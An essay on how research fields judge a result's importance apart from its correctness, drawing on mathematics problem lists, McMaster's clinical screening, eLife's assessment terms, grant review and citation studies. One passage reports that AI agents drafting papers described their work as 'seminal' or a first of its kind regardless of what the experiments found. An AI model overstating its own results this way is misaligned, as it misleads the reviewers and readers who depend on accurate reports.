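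People still have to judge what is important, but it can be very useful to make that judgement earlier. A panel can decide once, in public and before any results arrive, what it will count as important, and software can then apply that decision to thousands of results. Lists of open problems already work roughly like this, and they have the usual weaknesses of a proxy.

### Waiting to see whether people use it

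Another suggestion is that importance can be checked over time. If other people build on a result, it was important, and anyone can look up whether they did.

De Millo and colleagues describe how readers of a theorem restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it to prove other theorems, and connect it with other subjects. In 1964 Paul Cohen proved a theorem in set theory with a new technique called forcing, which was so radical that hardly anyone understood it. Others then reinterpreted it algebraically and found the generalisations useful. By 1979 graduate students studied it routinely, and nobody could seriously have doubted its importance.

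This is good evidence, but it arrives late. An editor, a funder or a company training an AI system usually has to act within months, while some results go unnoticed for decades before anyone uses them.

Whether a result gets used also depends on how much attention it gets. De Millo and colleagues cite the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which everyone ignored. Nobody could read them all, so mathematicians looked first at whatever was simple and attractive. De Millo and colleagues argue that mathematicians will probably never discover any important ideas that are not simple. They support this claim with examples and did not measure attention. If they are even partly right, a theorem can go unused because it was ugly or because its author explained it badly.

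Being cited and used in other papers does not show that a result matters, because fifty papers might rely on a lemma that nobody but their authors cares about. If engineers use a result to build something people need, then it has some importance, but a lack of use is much weaker evidence that a result is unimportant.

Using a result can even show that it matters before anyone has verified it. Engineers relied for years on the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm, which rearranges large tables of numbers so that computers can process them more easily. They knew from trials that it was far better than the original Cuthill–McKee, but mathematicians only proved this later.

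### Correctness rests on judgement too

De Millo and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that correctness and importance are so different. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. A mathematician explains the proof to colleagues, who look for mistakes, and then referees and readers check it too. They see a proof as a message to other people, which has little value until those people have absorbed it.

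In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. More recently, an American group and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. A third group then produced another proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider their proof. If mathematicians establish correctness this way, then checking correctness also depends on expert judgement, and checking importance may just need more of it.

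This seems largely right as a description of mathematics in 1979, but it failed as a forecast about computers. De Millo and colleagues thought that fully automatic verification was out of the question, and that a programmer who fed a real program into a verifier would never see the message "VERIFIED". Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that when an editor chose the paper for a book of classic papers, one of the editor's colleagues objected to its overreach. Lean now checks proofs that very few people could follow, without any social process. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, notes that it is much harder to get a proof accepted by a machine than by a knowledgeable mathematician, and that machine proofs have too much detail while human proofs have gaps.

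Checking a proof by machine still requires some human judgement. Granville (2023) foresees mathematicians using proof checkers without understanding how they work, and asks whether this would justify more confidence than the present system. Independent programs can check the formal derivation, as Pollack (1997) proposed in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim.

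The objection is therefore right that correctness involves judgement, but in mathematics people have reduced that judgement to reading a statement and its definitions and trusting a small program. Nobody has found a similar reduction for importance. A judge of importance has to know what else is true, what people are trying to do, and what they are likely to try next. Unlike the correctness of a proof from stated axioms, the importance of a result can also change without anyone having made a mistake, as it did for the syphilis studies.

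The objection is harder to answer for empirical research, where the evidence is never conclusive. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the regulator example, a probability of 90% is high enough to approve the treatment when harm is weighted at 50. If harm were weighted at 200, the regulator would need to be more than 95% sure.

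The philosopher Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave others to decide what to do. This would keep the payoffs out of the science, but scientists who advise governments may not be able to work that way. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, repairs it, and concludes that such advisers cannot avoid value judgements.

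If Rudner and Steele are right, somebody has to judge the stakes before anyone can say whether a check was strict enough. Views about importance would then help set the standard for verification, but passing the check still does not show that the result is important.

### If importance is subjective

If importance depends on what people want, perhaps someone who calls a result important is just expressing a preference, and it would make no sense to ask for evidence.

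The regulator's example shows why this goes too far. The regulator chose the payoffs, but it did not choose the resulting values of 5 for the perfect test and zero for the flawless trial. If it paid for that trial to help with its decision, it would be making a mistake by its own standards. In a more realistic case from Minelli and Baio, illness keeps people off work, and estimates of the cost are often very uncertain. Better data on this may be a priority for a government that counts costs to the whole of society, but they are irrelevant to a health service that counts only spending on health care. Analysts for either body could miscalculate what the data are worth to it, and a colleague could show them the error.

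Some comparisons hold whatever people want. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains the Blackwell order, which ranks one source of information above another if it is at least as useful for every possible decision. For example, changing some of a trial's results at random produces a noisy version that can never be worth more to anyone than the original. Researchers can confirm this from the error rates of the two versions, without asking about anyone's aims.

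The Blackwell order leaves most pairs of studies unranked. Suppose Test A catches every harmful treatment but wrongly flags a fifth of the helpful ones, while Test B never flags a helpful treatment but misses half of the harmful ones. With the regulator's original payoffs, Test A is worth 3.2 and Test B is worth 2.5. If the loss from harm is 15 instead of 50, Test A is worth nothing, because the regulator would approve the treatment even after a warning, and Test B is worth 0.75. Which test is better depends on how bad the harm is. The order also compares only studies of the same unknown fact, so it cannot rank a finding about enzymes against one about stars.

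Subjectivity causes a problem when people's aims conflict. The government and the health service can both calculate correctly and still disagree about which study to fund. More checking will not settle the disagreement, so they will have to negotiate, vote or leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

### What can be checked, and who has to decide first

Several claims about importance can be checked once somebody has settled what they mean.

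| Claim about a result | What somebody has to settle first | Who is in a position to settle it | What others can then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It solves a problem that matters | Which problems matter, and their exact wording | Specialists, and whoever posed the problem | Whether the result answers the problem as worded |
| It would change a decision | The options, the payoffs and the prior | The people responsible for the decision, with expert advice on the prior | The value-of-information calculation |
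| It works better than existing methods | What counts as better | The people who will use the method | The comparison, by running it again |
| Other people have built on it | Which uses count, and by what date | Whoever is making the assessment | Whether later work really depends on it |

When people settle more of the second column in advance, they can hand more of the rest over to software. Checking the last column will not show that they settled the second one well, as Weber argued about science. They can still give reasons for their choices, and evidence often bears on those reasons. For example, a regulator might change its payoffs after learning that patients fear a particular side effect far more than doctors had assumed.

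It makes sense to record correctness and significance separately because judging them requires such different inputs. King proposes that anyone evaluating an AI research system should report its correctness, novelty and scientific significance as separate measures, alongside others such as cost and safety, because a single score would hide the trade-offs between them. Suppose a reviewer gives one paper 10 out of 10 for correctness and 2 for significance, and gives another 6 for both. Both papers average 6, but the first needs no more work, while somebody should try to replicate the second.

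Trehan and Chopra also recommend checking correctness separately from scientific contribution, after trying to get AI agents to produce four machine-learning papers with as little human help as possible. Three of the attempts failed. The fourth led to a paper on detecting when users try to get around a chatbot's safety training, and a conference for AI-written research accepted it. The human reviewer called the work technically sound, but thought it would be more significant if it had also explored alternative methods. The agents, however, would describe their work as the first of its kind or as a "seminal" contribution when they wrote up results, whatever the experiments had found.

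## How have research fields decided which results are important?

Human authors have reasons to oversell their work too, so research fields usually ask someone else how important it is. Fields differ mainly in whom they ask and whether they ask before or after the research is done.

### Mathematicians name problems in advance

Mathematicians sometimes judge importance before a result exists, by publishing a list of problems they want solved. The German mathematician David Hilbert presented the most famous list in Paris in August 1900. In the published lecture, *Mathematical Problems*, he said a good problem should be clear, because complicated problems put people off, and difficult enough to be enticing, but not so difficult that all effort is wasted. A commentary in the Indian mathematics magazine Bhavana asks how anyone could know in advance that a problem is not out of reach.

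These criteria help predict whether people will work on a problem, but a good chess puzzle meets them too. Hilbert thought it "difficult and often impossible" to judge a problem's value beforehand, because the value depends on what science gains from the problem. His own list of 23 problems supports this. According to the encyclopedia article *Hilbert's problems*, the sixth, which was to find axioms for physics, now seems less important than it did in 1900. The fourth is too vague to have a definite answer. The last was a general call for work on the calculus of variations, a subject Hilbert thought mathematicians had neglected.

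A century later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. According to the institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, four members of its advisory board chose them after consulting other leading mathematicians. The institute wanted to recognise some of the hardest problems of the time, encourage people to work on them, and make it known that mathematics still had many significant problems.

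All seven Clay problems had already resisted attempts to solve them when they were listed. The importance of an old problem is easier to judge because mathematicians have had time to find out what depends on it. For example, they had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and Clay's, so a proof of the hypothesis would establish all those results at once. Listing a problem also settles whether it matters before anyone solves it. The Navier–Stokes equations are the subject of another Clay problem, so when OpenAI announced its proof in 2026, nobody had to explain why the question was worth asking.

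Lists of open problems can only include questions that somebody already knows how to state. Hilbert's tenth problem asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. No such procedure exists, but mathematicians could not have proved this in 1900, because nobody had defined precisely what counts as a procedure. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing supplied definitions in 1936, while working on a different question of Hilbert's, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such procedure exists for the equations in 1970. Turing's definition, which nobody could have offered a prize for in 1900, became part of the foundation of computer science and now matters to far more people than the tenth problem does.

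Problem lists also cover very little of mathematics. Ulam estimated that mathematicians proved 200,000 theorems a year. Hardly any of these settled a famous problem, so editors and referees had to judge the rest one at a time. Neither Hilbert's list nor the Clay Institute's included figures on how many mathematicians agreed with the selection.

### Doctors check soundness first, then relevance

Doctors need to know which new papers should change how they treat patients, and few of those papers answer a question that anyone listed in advance. Researchers at McMaster University in Canada have worked since the 1980s on ways to identify the papers that should change treatment. A history of medical updating services in the James Lind Library credits them with a major advance in *ACP Journal Club*, which began in 1991. They first screened studies for validity using explicit rules, and only then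 asked practising clinicians whether the studies that passed were relevant and newsworthy.

*The McMaster Health Information Research Unit* (Lokker, McKibbon and colleagues, 2024) describes how software now searches about 125 journals every night, which the team selected from more than 800. The software uses filters that look for words typical of strong study designs. To develop these filters, staff classified 49,028 articles by hand, then tested thousands of combinations of search terms against their own decisions.

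Trained staff then appraise the articles that pass the filters, using different criteria for each type of study, and a clinician with expertise in research methods reviews their assessments. Articles that meet the criteria go to doctors in each relevant discipline, drawn from a pool of about 6,000 clinicians around the world. The doctors rate each article from 1 to 7 for relevance to their practice and for newsworthiness, meaning how much useful new information it contains. According to the McMaster Health Information Research Unit's *Overview of the article selection (CAP), rating (MORE™), and dissemination*, the system contacts at least four doctors per discipline and averages at least three ratings. The service sends out an article only if it averages 4 or more on both scales in at least one discipline.

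The counts for 2019 come from Lokker, Abdelkader and colleagues, in *Machine learning to increase the efficiency of a literature surveillance system*:

| Stage | Who or what decides | Articles remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All items in the chosen journals | The team, by choosing the journals | 59,052 |
| Search filters | Software | 17,349 |
| Appraisal for soundness | Trained staff | 3,749 |
| Ratings for relevance and newsworthiness | Practising clinicians | Varies by discipline and by the reader's own cut-off |

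Only about 6% of the articles reached the clinicians. A doctor can cut the number further by asking for only those that score at least 6 on both scales.

The two rating scales, relevance and newsworthiness, roughly substitute for calculating the value of information, since they account for a doctor's decisions and what she already knows. The two ratings often differ. Haynes, Cotoi and colleagues (2006) found in *Second-Order Peer Review of the Medical Literature for Clinical Practitioners* that clinicians rated systematic reviews, which pool the existing studies on a question, as more relevant than original studies but less newsworthy.

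Staff agree closely about soundness, with a kappa above 0.80 for every category of article. Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Clinicians' relevance ratings differ more systematically. By October 2005, 2,139 clinicians had rated 5,892 articles, giving 45,462 ratings in all, and Haynes and colleagues found that primary care doctors gave lower ratings than specialists did. Both groups may be right, since a paper on heart valves can be essential to a cardiologist and useless to a family doctor. The McMaster system allows for this by averaging ratings within each discipline. But the difference between the groups does not show how closely two cardiologists agree with each other.

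Doctors seem to find the service worth using. Of 98 physicians in Northern Ontario who signed up for a trial, 88 used the service a total of 3,136 times over 18 months. This is decent evidence that the ratings were helpful, but it does not show that patients did better.

The team also makes some judgements of importance before any clinician rates an article, by choosing the journals and rejecting laboratory research, however sound. When McMaster staff screened the articles that 170 journals had published in 2000, 95% of those in the *Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews* passed, but only 2.8% of those in the *American Journal of Gastroenterology*. *What do evidence-based secondary journals tell us* attributes the low figure partly to the amount of preclinical work in that journal. Rejecting this work is sensible for a service that helps doctors treat their current patients. But it would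 be a bad way to decide which research matters to medicine, because a discovery in mice may eventually help more patients than most of the year's trials.

The team has automated more of the screening by training software on past staff decisions. In a test on 5,253 new articles, the software rejected 2,397. Staff checked 584 of those rejections and found four that should have passed. Practising clinicians still rate articles for relevance and newsworthiness.

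### Journals report the two judgements separately

At a traditional journal, reviewers comment on both soundness and importance, and the editor turns their comments into a single decision to accept or reject. Authors may learn why their paper was rejected, but readers cannot tell whether the editor judged it unsound or unimportant.

*PLOS ONE*, which the non-profit Public Library of Science launched in 2006, dropped importance as a criterion for publication. Its reviewers judge only whether the research meets a high technical standard and whether the data support the conclusions. The founders expected readers to judge importance after publication. This policy gives sound replications and negative results a place to appear. It also allowed the journal to grow to more than 30,000 papers in 2013. Nobody can read that many, so readers need some other way to find the important ones.

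The biology journal *eLife* still judges both the significance of a paper's findings and the strength of its evidence, but it no longer accepts or rejects papers after review. Instead, eLife explains, the editors and reviewers write a short public assessment with a separate set of terms for each judgment. In its *Review Process*, eLife asks each reviewer to say who will find the work useful and to consider its likely impact within the field, outside it or in society.

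*eLife* rates the importance of a paper's findings separately from the strength of its evidence, which it describes in terms ranging from "inadequate" to "exceptional". A paper can rate high on one scale and low on the other. One of the journal's invented examples reports the "fundamental" discovery of a new way for mammalian cells to move, but some of the supporting analyses are "inadequate". Another uses "solid" methods to produce a merely "useful" inventory of genes whose activity changes as the human heart ages.

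The words themselves work less well. Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical appraisal of eLife’s assessment vocabulary*, showed 301 people, nearly all with doctorates, short statements about imaginary studies. Each statement used one of the terms, without its definition, and participants scored the study from 0 to 100. These were the results for significance:

| Term | What *eLife* means by it | Median score from readers |
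|---|---|---|
| Landmark | Profound implications and probably widespread influence | 94 |
| Fundamental | A substantial advance on a major research question | 83 |
| Important | Implications beyond one subfield | 72 |
| Valuable | Implications within one subfield | 70 |
| Useful | Narrow importance and scope | 60 |

Only 20% of participants gave scores that put all five importance terms in the intended order, and 15% did so for the evidence terms. Hardwicke and colleagues also tested plainer phrases, from "very low importance" to "very high importance", and 62% of participants got the order right. The researchers chose the word "importance" because readers might confuse "significance" with statistical significance.

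The mix-up between "important" and "valuable" affects most of what *eLife* publishes. Adamson, in *The eLife Model*, examined 2,051 articles that had gone through the whole process. In their final versions, 48.8% were rated "important" and 32.0% "valuable". So about four in five articles have one of these two labels, which readers scored two points apart. The editors and reviewers may be making a real distinction, but readers who have not looked up the definitions will miss most of it.

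Adamson also compared the first and final versions. The rating for evidence improved in 43.8% of articles, but the rating for significance improved in only 20.3% and usually stayed the same. According to Adamson, this is because authors can strengthen their evidence with new experiments, while the implications of their work depend largely on the question they started with. This fits the argument that importance comes from outside the result, although reviewers may also just be slow to change their minds about importance.

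In October 2026 another journal, *eNeuro*, announced that it would adopt *eLife*'s scales. In *eNeuro Assessments*, Iordanova (2026) says the new assessments will replace the significance statements authors used to write about their own papers. Reviewers will propose terms, then agree on them with two editors. *eNeuro* has also added a sixth level to the significance scale, for findings without a notable impact, so reviewers can call a paper sound but peripheral. Unfortunately, this level is labelled "Not Significant", which many readers will take as a comment on the p-values.

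### Funders judge past work and future plans

Governments also need to decide which research matters, because they pay for much of it. The United Kingdom does this partly through the Research Excellence Framework, in which panels made up mostly of academics grade work that universities have already published. The results, which come out every several years, help determine how much public money each university gets.

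In the 2021 exercise the panels used three criteria. Originality was how far the work made an important and innovative contribution to its field. Significance was how far it had influenced, or could influence, scholarly thought, policy or practice. Rigour covered the coherence of the work and the soundness of its methods. Because significance included possible influence, assessors could give a high grade to a recent paper that nobody had used yet, but they had to forecast how much influence it would have.

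The panels combine all three criteria into one grade, from one star to four, or leave the work unclassified. The funding bodies do not publish grades for individual papers, so an outsider cannot see whether a paper lost a star because it was careless or because it was uninteresting. They assess benefits outside universities separately, through case studies, and require the underlying research to be of at least two-star quality. This resembles the McMaster system, because the work has to meet a quality standard before anyone assesses its benefits.

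The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, judges research before it begins. Until 2025 its reviewers scored most proposals on five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. In January 2025 the NIH reorganised these into three factors. Reviewers now give one score for the importance of the research, which covers significance and innovation, and another for its rigour and feasibility. For the third factor, the team's expertise and resources, they say only whether these are good enough for the project. The NIH hoped the change would stop reviewers from favouring famous scientists and institutions.

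Scoring importance and rigour separately makes it easier to see when a proposal has a good plan for answering an unimportant question. NIH reviewers also give each proposal an overall score for its likely impact, but the NIH has no formula for deriving it from the other scores, so two reviewers who agree on both importance and rigour can still rank the same proposals differently.

### How closely do the judges agree?

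Many researchers assume that experts agree more about rigour than about importance. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* calls rigour "arguably the most critical and least subjective" of the three qualities, but found only one earlier study that even partly tested whether reviewers agree on each.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of experts assessed comments by human and AI reviewers on papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. For human reviewers' comments, the experts agreed 85% of the time on whether a comment was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. For AI comments, the figures were 88% and 59%.

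Part of this gap arises because the experts had two options for correctness and three for significance, which made chance agreement more likely on correctness. They also thought most of the comments were correct, and two people who nearly always say "correct" will nearly always agree. The published counts imply that for 98 of the 568 human comments, at least one expert thought the comment was wrong, but both thought so for only about 11. So the experts were not very consistent at spotting errors either. A comment on a paper is also a much smaller thing to judge than the paper itself.

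Reviewers of grant proposals have a reputation for disagreeing, and one study of mock reviews even put their reliability at zero. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, warn against reading too much into such figures, partly because that study used only top-quality proposals. A simple model shows why this matters. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals:

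$$\text{reliability}=\frac{\text{variance in merit}}{\text{variance in merit}+\text{variance from reviewers}}$$

Suppose the merit of proposals has a standard deviation of 1 point and a reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7. Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from merit, is then 1/(1 + 0.49), or about 0.67. If the same reviewers see only the best proposals, whose merit has a standard deviation of 0.2, reliability falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.49), or about 0.08. The reviewers' errors are the same size as before, but the proposals differ much less in merit. Funders usually have to make their hardest choices among proposals like these.

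The essay *Disagreements in peer review* argues that differences between reviewers can be a strength, and that there would be less point in asking several reviewers if funders expected them to agree. The argument is more convincing for judgments of importance than for judgments of correctness. If two mathematicians disagree about whether a proof has a gap, one of them is wrong. But a cardiologist and a family doctor can rate the same trial very differently and both be right about their own patients, so an average of their ratings would be no use to either of them.

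### Where the judgement comes in

All these systems rely on people to judge importance, and they mostly treat soundness as a separate matter. They put the judgement of importance in different places:

| System | Who judges importance | What they judge | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem lists in mathematics | A few eminent mathematicians | Questions | Before anyone has an answer |
| NIH | Reviewers from related fields | Research plans | Before the work starts |
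| *eLife* and *eNeuro* | Reviewers and editors | Findings | During peer review |
| McMaster | Clinicians in each discipline | Findings that have passed the appraisal | Soon after publication |
| *PLOS ONE* | Readers | Published papers | At any time after publication |
| Research Excellence Framework | Panels of academics | Published work | Often years after publication |

Judges at the top of the table cannot be swayed by how the results turned out, but they will miss anything nobody thought to ask for, such as Turing's definition of a procedure. Judges further down can recognise the importance of an unexpected result, but only after someone has paid for the research, and they have far more material to review.

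The Clay Institute had to judge the importance of its seven problems only once, but for each article McMaster needs at least three new ratings from doctors in each relevant discipline. Ten times as many sound papers would therefore require ten times as many ratings, even if software did all the appraisal.

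## Do citation counts measure importance?

Researchers cite earlier work whenever they write a paper, so a database can count the citations to millions of papers without asking anyone to rate the papers. Universities use these counts when they hire and promote staff, and some governments use them to assess research institutions.

Scientists are supposed to cite the work they relied on, so a paper with many citations should be one that many people have relied on. Eugene Garfield, an American information scientist, proposed a citation index in 1955 and later created the Science Citation Index. But according to *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, he thought that citations reflect a paper's "utility" rather than its quality or impact.

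### What a citation records

Authors also cite papers to give background, to criticise a rival, or to support something they had already decided to say. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) report a survey in which 9,380 authors rated 17,154 references by how much each had influenced the choices they made in their own papers, from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the whole project). They gave 54% of the references a 1 or a 2. They had discovered about two-fifths of the references only after the early stages of the project.

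The weak citations went mostly to rarely cited papers, so they undermine citation counts less than it might seem. A reference with a single citation had a 6.2% chance of being a major influence (a 4 or a 5), compared with 15.6% for a paper with 1,000 citations and 20.6% for one with 10,000. Citation counts therefore probably understate how much more influence highly cited papers have.

Some of a famous paper's influence comes from its fame. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed randomly chosen respondents how many citations each reference had. When a paper was in the less-cited half of its field, respondents who saw the count rated its significance, novelty and overall quality lower than those who did not. A low count can therefore make a paper look less important, which gives researchers less reason to read it carefully.

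Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, review several decades of work on what citations mean. They divide research quality into soundness, originality, scientific value and value to society. They conclude that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, but found no evidence that citations reflect soundness, originality or value to society. At best, a citation count measures how much a result matters to other researchers. A trial that changes how doctors treat a common illness may matter far more to patients than one would guess from its citations.

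A later study by Aksnes, Piro and Fossum, *Citation metrics covary with researchers' assessments of the quality of their works* (2023), is more favourable to citation counts. But researchers often know how many citations their own papers have, which may affect how they rate those papers.

A paper can be cited often because it is useful, without being an important discovery. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, note that the most cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982 has been the same one, which describes a quick way to measure how much protein is in a sample. Biologists cite it because they use the method all the time, but few would call it the greatest discovery in their subject.

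### What chemists chose

Borchardt, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Perception of the importance of chemistry research papers*, compared citations with chemists' opinions of the 63 papers in one 2003 issue of the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. Ten years after the issue came out, 363 chemists picked the three papers they considered most significant, using their own definition of the word. They also picked the three they thought had the most citations, the three they would point out to other chemists, and the three they would tell anybody about.

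The table shows how closely each set of choices matched the actual citation counts in 2013. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| What the researchers compared with citations | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Chemists' guesses at the most cited papers | 0.33 |
| Papers they considered most significant | 0.20 |
| Papers they would tell anybody about | 0.10 |
| Papers they would point out to other chemists | 0.06 |
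| The corresponding author's h-index | 0.47 |

An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. The best predictor of a paper's citations was therefore how often people had cited its author's work, not what chemists thought of the paper.

*The JACS Challenge*, a blog post about the survey, gives two examples. One paper showed other chemists how to build their own coatings that stop proteins from sticking to a surface. It had 325 citations but received only four picks. The other paper, about TNA, a chemical relative of DNA that may bear on the origin of life, had 59 citations and received 19.

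Borchardt and colleagues conclude that chemists see significance and citations as different things, but their data only partly support this. The chemists' choices for "most significant" and "most cited" had a correlation of 0.9, so the chemists seem to have expected significant papers to be highly cited but guessed badly which papers those were. The survey cannot show whether the chemists or the citations were the better judge of significance. Its respondents volunteered through blogs and social media, and more than half were organic chemists.

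Another survey had similar results. In *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (2016), researchers chose which of two papers had had more impact. When at least one of the papers was by somebody else, their choices either didn't correlate with citations or correlated negatively.

### Recognition can take decades

A paper that gets few citations for many years and then suddenly gets a lot is known as a sleeping beauty. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a "beauty coefficient", *B*, to measure how far a paper fits this description:

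$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\ell_t-c_t}{\max\{1,\,c_t\}},\qquad \ell_t=\frac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t+c_0$$

Here *c*ₜ is the number of citations the paper gets in year *t* after publication, and *t*ₘ is the year in which it gets the most. To calculate *B*, you draw a straight line from the first year's count to the peak. For each year up to the peak, you measure how far the real count falls below the line, and divide that gap by the real count, or by 1 if the count is zero. Then you add up the results.

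Suppose a paper gets 20 citations over six years, most of them in the last:

| Year after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Gap | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Gap divided by citations (or by 1) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to *B* = 16.5. A second paper might also get 20 citations, but with yearly counts of 0, 15, 2, 2, 1, 0. Its citations peak after one year and never fall below its line before then, so its *B* is 0. After three years, an evaluator would count 17 citations for the second paper and one for the first.

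Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for more than 22 million papers. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data, had a *B* of 3,978, and its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. The 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete had a similar rise starting in 1994. Garfield's own 1955 proposal for a citation index drew few citations for almost 50 years.

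Sleeping beauties often start attracting citations because another field finds a use for them. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from outside their own field. A 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide ranked second. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene and gave chemists a new reason to want graphite oxide, but the recipe had been just as correct in 1958. The opposite happened to the studies of syphilis and climate.

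How common delayed recognition is depends on where you draw the line. Ke and colleagues say that sleeping beauties are far from exceptional, while *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition "more or less rare". Both descriptions are defensible, because the vast majority of papers have a low *B* but no clear gap separates them from the rest. Growth in a field can also exaggerate the effect. *Slow reception and under-citedness in climate change research* finds that delayed recognition is common among classic climate papers, including those of Charles David Keeling, who measured the rise of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But the number of climate papers published per year grew about tenfold between 1991 and 2010, so there were also far more papers that could cite the classics.

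The coefficient can identify only papers whose citations eventually rose. More than a third of the 35 million papers in the database had no citations, and Ke and colleagues left these out. If any of them contains an important result that nobody has noticed, its citation count is the same as that of a paper that deserved to be ignored.

Inventors and scientists also discover different papers late. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated two beauty coefficients for each of about 850,000 biomedical papers, one from citations in patents and one from citations in papers. The correlation between the two was only 0.09.

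### New ideas and short deadlines

Delay would matter less if it affected all kinds of research equally. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tested whether it does, using 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001. They looked for articles that cited pairs of journals no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that were less closely related. For example, the first article to cite both a glaciology journal and a labour economics journal would score highly.

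Wang and colleagues found that highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited, but less likely to be among them when only the first few years of citations were counted. Novel papers also tended to appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected, which is roughly the average number of recent citations to the articles a journal published in the previous two years. A funder who looked at early citations and the journal's name would therefore tend to pass over novel work. An AI system trained to predict early citations would probably learn the same bias.

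Citing an unusual pair of journals is only a rough sign of a new idea, since an author can cite two distant fields without having anything new to say about either. The study also uses later citations to show that early ones mislead. This is good evidence against counting citations only in the first few years, but it cannot show whether citation counts accurately measure importance in the long run.

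### False findings attract citations too

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers whose experiments other teams had repeated. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. Researchers acknowledged the failed replication in only 12% of the later citations that were checked.

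Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards when a result is more interesting. They cite prediction markets in which experts bet on whether results would replicate. The experts predicted the outcomes well, and the papers they doubted tended to have more citations. The data cannot show that journals accepted those papers because of lower standards, since they include no rejected papers.

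The size of the gap is also uncertain. It was largest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, and among the psychology papers alone it was small and not statistically significant. In systems biology, the gap was reversed. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that models published from 2013 to 2020 averaged 3.4 more citations if others could reproduce them.

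Researchers seem to cite a paper less after it fails to replicate, but not by much. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap once the replications came out. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied a much larger sample of 228 failures and estimated that citations declined by 14% on average. This is probably the better estimate for psychology, and it means most of the citations continued.

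A citation count is a poor check on correctness. A false finding can still influence research, for instance by leading other laboratories to pursue an idea that doesn't work, and its citations will reflect that influence. A university that rewards researchers for citations will therefore also reward them for influential false findings.

### Large fields keep citing the same papers

More papers might be expected to mean more competition for the top places. Chu and Evans found the opposite in about 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014. As a field grew, its most cited papers took a larger share of the citations. These are their figures for electrical and electronic engineering:

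| Papers published per year | Share of citations going to the top 0.1% of papers | Share going to the top 1% | Share going to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The ranking of the most cited papers changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 in a field publishing 1,000 papers a year and about 0.74 in a field publishing 100,000.

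Chu and Evans offer two explanations. Readers who cannot keep up will fall back on well-known papers and judge new work by how it relates to them. New ideas also arrive so quickly that they compete for attention before any has had time to spread. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is observational. Fields usually grow as they age. Size still seemed to matter after Chu and Evans allowed for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes. A mature field may also cite the same papers because they are its foundations.

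If their explanation is right, citations are the least useful guide where people most need help choosing what to read. The data stop in 2014, well before AI systems could write papers, but a sudden increase in AI-written papers would create the conditions they describe.

### Why citations work better for universities than for papers

Citations look much better when people use them to compare whole institutions. An official review of the United Kingdom's 2014 Research Excellence Framework found a correlation of only about 0.2 to 0.4 between a paper's citations and its star grade. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK*, argued that the review was wrong to test individual papers, because the exercise is meant to assess universities.

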